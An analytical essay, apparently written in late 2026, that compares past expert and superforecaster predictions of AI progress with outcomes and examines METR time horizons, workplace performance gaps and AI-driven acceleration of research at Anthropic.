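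Not all of the experts were surprised. A quarter of them had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter had given 10% or less. In late 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem (isinlor, 2020). People were more cautious when the AI had to work entirely by itself. Another Metaculus question, opened in 2024, requires this and also requires the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035.

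LEAP's short-range forecasts for software were also too low. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster said 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the record reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. At its recent pace, the record would pass 3.4 hours in a little over two weeks. METR has since reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but those are for 50% success on a newer set of tasks, so they can't be used to score this forecast exactly.

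An earlier wave of the survey asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had solved three different problems between them. Luck has a large effect on the score with so few problems. The forecast was still too low, because it was for the best score by any model, and models get many chances.

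### Two sets of benchmark forecasts

By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of the questions put to the 169 participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

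| Result that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. The results were closely related, so the combined chances should be much higher. But all four together can't be more likely than the least likely one, so the chance was at most 2.3% based on the superforecasters' forecasts and at most 8.6% based on the experts'.

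The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost more than either group had predicted. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain their errors about AI. One clue is that a simple rule that extended current trends did better than the individual forecasters over all 38 questions. Many of those questions were not about AI, but AI benchmark scores were rising steeply.

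People who expected rapid progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI analyzed a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers and had been recruited through social media and a newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
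|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. That is a good record for a year in which the FrontierMath score rose twentyfold, although the first big jump, to 24%, became public early enough for many participants to know about it.

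The same people were less accurate about effects outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the gap, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in the year. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

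### Do the errors run one way?

Since 2022, experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, programming and reading. The errors appear in the 2022 tournament, the 2023 ESPAI and three LEAP questions, so a single badly worded question can't explain them. The most likely cause is that forecasters gave too little weight to trends they could have looked up.

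Outside those fields, the 2016 forecasts were about right overall, but those for robots and some games were too early. Forecasters seem to have misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive more than the overall pace of progress. In 2016, the median respondent expected robots to fold laundry about 30 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants. Proofs suit machines because a computer can check them, while a robot learning to fold laundry has to practice on real shirts or imperfect simulations.

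HLMI arrives only when machines have mastered the last task, so its date would not change if 38 of the 39 tasks in the ESPAI came twenty years early and wiring a house came when forecast. Success in mathematics is more relevant to LEAP's AGI, which leaves out physical work and requires only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, though most office tasks can't be checked automatically the way a proof can.

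One early milestone is only weak evidence about the rest. Suppose someone in 2023 thought it equally likely that the respondents' predicted waits were right and that every wait was twice as long as it should have been. On the same simple curve as before, the chance of solving a long-standing problem within three years is about 7% in the first case and 14% in the second. Seeing it solved that soon should raise their confidence in the second case from 50% to about 66%. If the second case is true, the 24-year wait for HLMI shrinks to 12, and the date moves from 2047 to 2035.

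But a third possibility fits the result much better: mathematics alone was about to move quickly. If AI really had a 50% chance of success in mathematics within three years, the result needs no general acceleration to explain it. The other theorems of autumn 2026 do little to change this, since they came from a few similar models at two companies. Early results in unrelated fields would be better evidence of a general acceleration. Forecasts did underestimate progress in programming and reading, which is some evidence for it, but the late arrival of the laundry robot is evidence against it.

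People who forecast the short term well still disagree about the long term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risks. So nobody can yet choose a date for AGI by following the forecasters with the best record.

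The record justifies moving experts' dates somewhat earlier for intellectual work, especially where a computer can check the results. But the size of the error in mathematics shouldn't be applied to every other forecast. AI solved a long-standing mathematical problem about 24 years before the 2023 respondents' 50% date. Subtracting 24 years from their 50% date for HLMI would give 2023, the year they answered the survey, when HLMI did not exist.

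## How near do the AI systems of 2026 come to slightly superhuman general intelligence?

Existing AI systems are more direct evidence of how much work is left than any forecast. By December 2026, AI could prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, and it usually matched or beat skilled professionals on programming tasks with checkable answers. It still fell short of HLMI and of LEAP's definition of AGI, mainly in physical work and in office work that a computer can't check.

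### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization measures a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate:

1. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to finish as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
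2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the system has an 80% chance on a task of 6 hours 45 minutes, but a 99% chance only on a task of about 16 minutes.

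A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they finish. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at two-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

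By early 2026 these tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

### The 27-hour figure

METR therefore added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would take them from one hour to 27 in about 17 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually did at least as well as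 the skilled people METR tested.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The 27-hour figure is close to her January guess, but the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when only a few people finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty in METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and an error that large would put the true value of the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is more reliable because multiplying every task's time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. But if METR hired stronger people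 for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. The best models passed 30 minutes before March 2025, so this unevenness affects the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

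The kind of task affects time horizons more than either correction does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy to check than on METR's suite. The author had expected a factor of about four. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

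### Ordinary work

AI does much worse on tasks from real workplaces. In November, OpenAI published data on its own coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference (running a trained model). A success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

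The gap seems larger at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the company data with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Naam calculates that, for the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents could do real research tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks took a person about 12 minutes or less.

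Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests were too vague or impossible, no system could reach 80% success at any task length. A fair comparison needs the success rate of a skilled employee given the same requests. But impossible tasks can't explain all of the agents' failures, because the agents also did far worse at some kinds of work than at others.

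*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is one small research group judging by its own standard, but LEAP's standard, the 90th-percentile professional, is higher.

### What the systems still lack

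METR's tasks are almost all in software, machine learning and computer security, so even a perfect score would be no evidence that a robot could wire a house or care for a patient. HLMI and FAOL both include such work.

AI systems are weak even at computer work when the answers can't be checked. Training a model by practice is difficult when success is vague or takes years to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are evidently improving at this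 task, but the bar must be lower than producing a design METR finds useful.

Small failure rates matter more as jobs get longer. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't detect its mistakes, will finish a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time. METR doesn't report time horizons for 99% success, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. So there is no good public measure of the reliability an employer would want before leaving a system unsupervised.

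Learning during long work is harder to measure. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, since the people it tests don't already know the project. An employee who has spent years on a project may need far less time. So matching a newcomer over 27 hours of work is a lower standard than matching an experienced colleague, and a system that doesn't turn experience into lasting skill starts each project as a newcomer.

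*A Definition of AGI* measures this weakness directly. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories. Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for the models of late 2026. Even newer scores would miss some progress, because a model with full marks for mathematics can't score higher by proving a famous theorem.

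Finally, faster coding doesn't speed up finished work by the same amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company expected overall progress to speed up less, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and get other people to accept it. Some of this delay comes from how companies work rather than what AI can do, but a system that could do the whole job would also handle those steps.

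| Definition | Met by December 2026? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | No | Many professions involve physical work |
| HLMI and FAOL | No | Physical work, reliability |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Office work without checkable answers |
| Loosemore and Goertzel | No | People still direct AI research |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Probably not | Storing new long-term memories |

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

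Loosemore and Goertzel's threshold, an AI able to understand and improve its own design, matters most for later AI progress. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

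METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
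| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

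METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

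Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

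METR also ran a small experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the experiment covered a single task with an easily measured goal, which is a different kind of work from choosing a research direction.

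In its September post, OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For now, people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In the calculation about repeated improvement, progress accelerates if each step speeds up the builders more than it adds to the work of the next step. A doubled pace suggests that this was happening at Anthropic in 2026. It doesn't show that the process will continue, and a twofold speed-up with people still in charge is well short of an intelligence explosion.

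### Has it arrived, is it close, or is something missing?

Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived and Greg Brockman's reference to an "AGI era" would be true only under a looser definition than any in the table above. If AGI means a system that can attempt almost any written question, it arrived some time ago, but such a system may be worse than a competent employee at most jobs.

The view that slightly superhuman AI is close has better support. Shengjia Zhao and other employees of the leading companies have said publicly that it is close. Brinsa reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI systems were doing a growing share of the work on their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. These people see unreleased systems, and a call to slow down doesn't look like ordinary advertising. But they also work for companies whose value depends on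 how powerful people think AI will become.

Others think the benchmarks are misleading. Naam accepts that current AI is impressive but argues, based on OpenAI's data from June to October, that its ability to do real work is growing much more slowly than the time-horizon charts imply. Those data cover a short period and come from inside one company. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move toward testing models on such tasks.

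Emily Bender and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru go further. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (roughly, "Is superintelligence near? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"; Gebru and Bender 2026), they argue that the mathematical results companies announced that summer were less original than they seemed, and that the hacking incidents mostly showed poor security. They may be right about some of those announcements. But AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is no longer convincing to dismiss AI's success in mathematics in general as unoriginal.

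Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. Most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey likewise doubted that scaling up would be enough. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company developing systems that would understand the physical world, keep lasting memories and plan, which are roughly the abilities that current systems lack.

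Much of this disagreement is about whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. Optimists can point to the models' improvement at designing tests of AI, though skeptics can reply that METR found none of the designs useful. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects that trends on tasks like this one will remain hard to establish, so the disagreement may continue even as the models improve.

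### Which kinds of "too hard" survive?

Machines have surpassed people in mathematics, which refutes the claim that they can't do so in any demanding intellectual work. This doesn't show that a slightly superhuman AGI is possible, because no existing system is one. But someone who still thinks AGI impossible needs to name an ability that machines can't acquire and explain why it differs from those they have acquired.

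The claim that such AI would take more resources than any civilization could gather has also become much less plausible. Companies reached 27-hour horizons with existing chips and power stations. The remaining abilities could in principle take vastly more resources, but if they did, we would expect little progress on them. Models have improved at one of the judgment tasks within a year, although one task is too little evidence to rule the claim out.

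The claim that current methods will stall is stronger, but it now applies only to particular abilities. Judgment, learning from experience and physical skill may each need a new idea, and the 2026 results come mostly from fields where a computer can check the answer. The prediction that progress would stop in general has failed.

How far off slightly superhuman AI is depends on the definition. For HLMI, a wait of decades is still easy to defend, because robots would have to master every kind of physical work. For LEAP's AGI, anyone who expects such a wait has to think either that the growth of time horizons will slow sharply, or that it will continue while AI gets better at ordinary office work much more slowly. The data from OpenAI and Epoch AI make the second possibility quite realistic.
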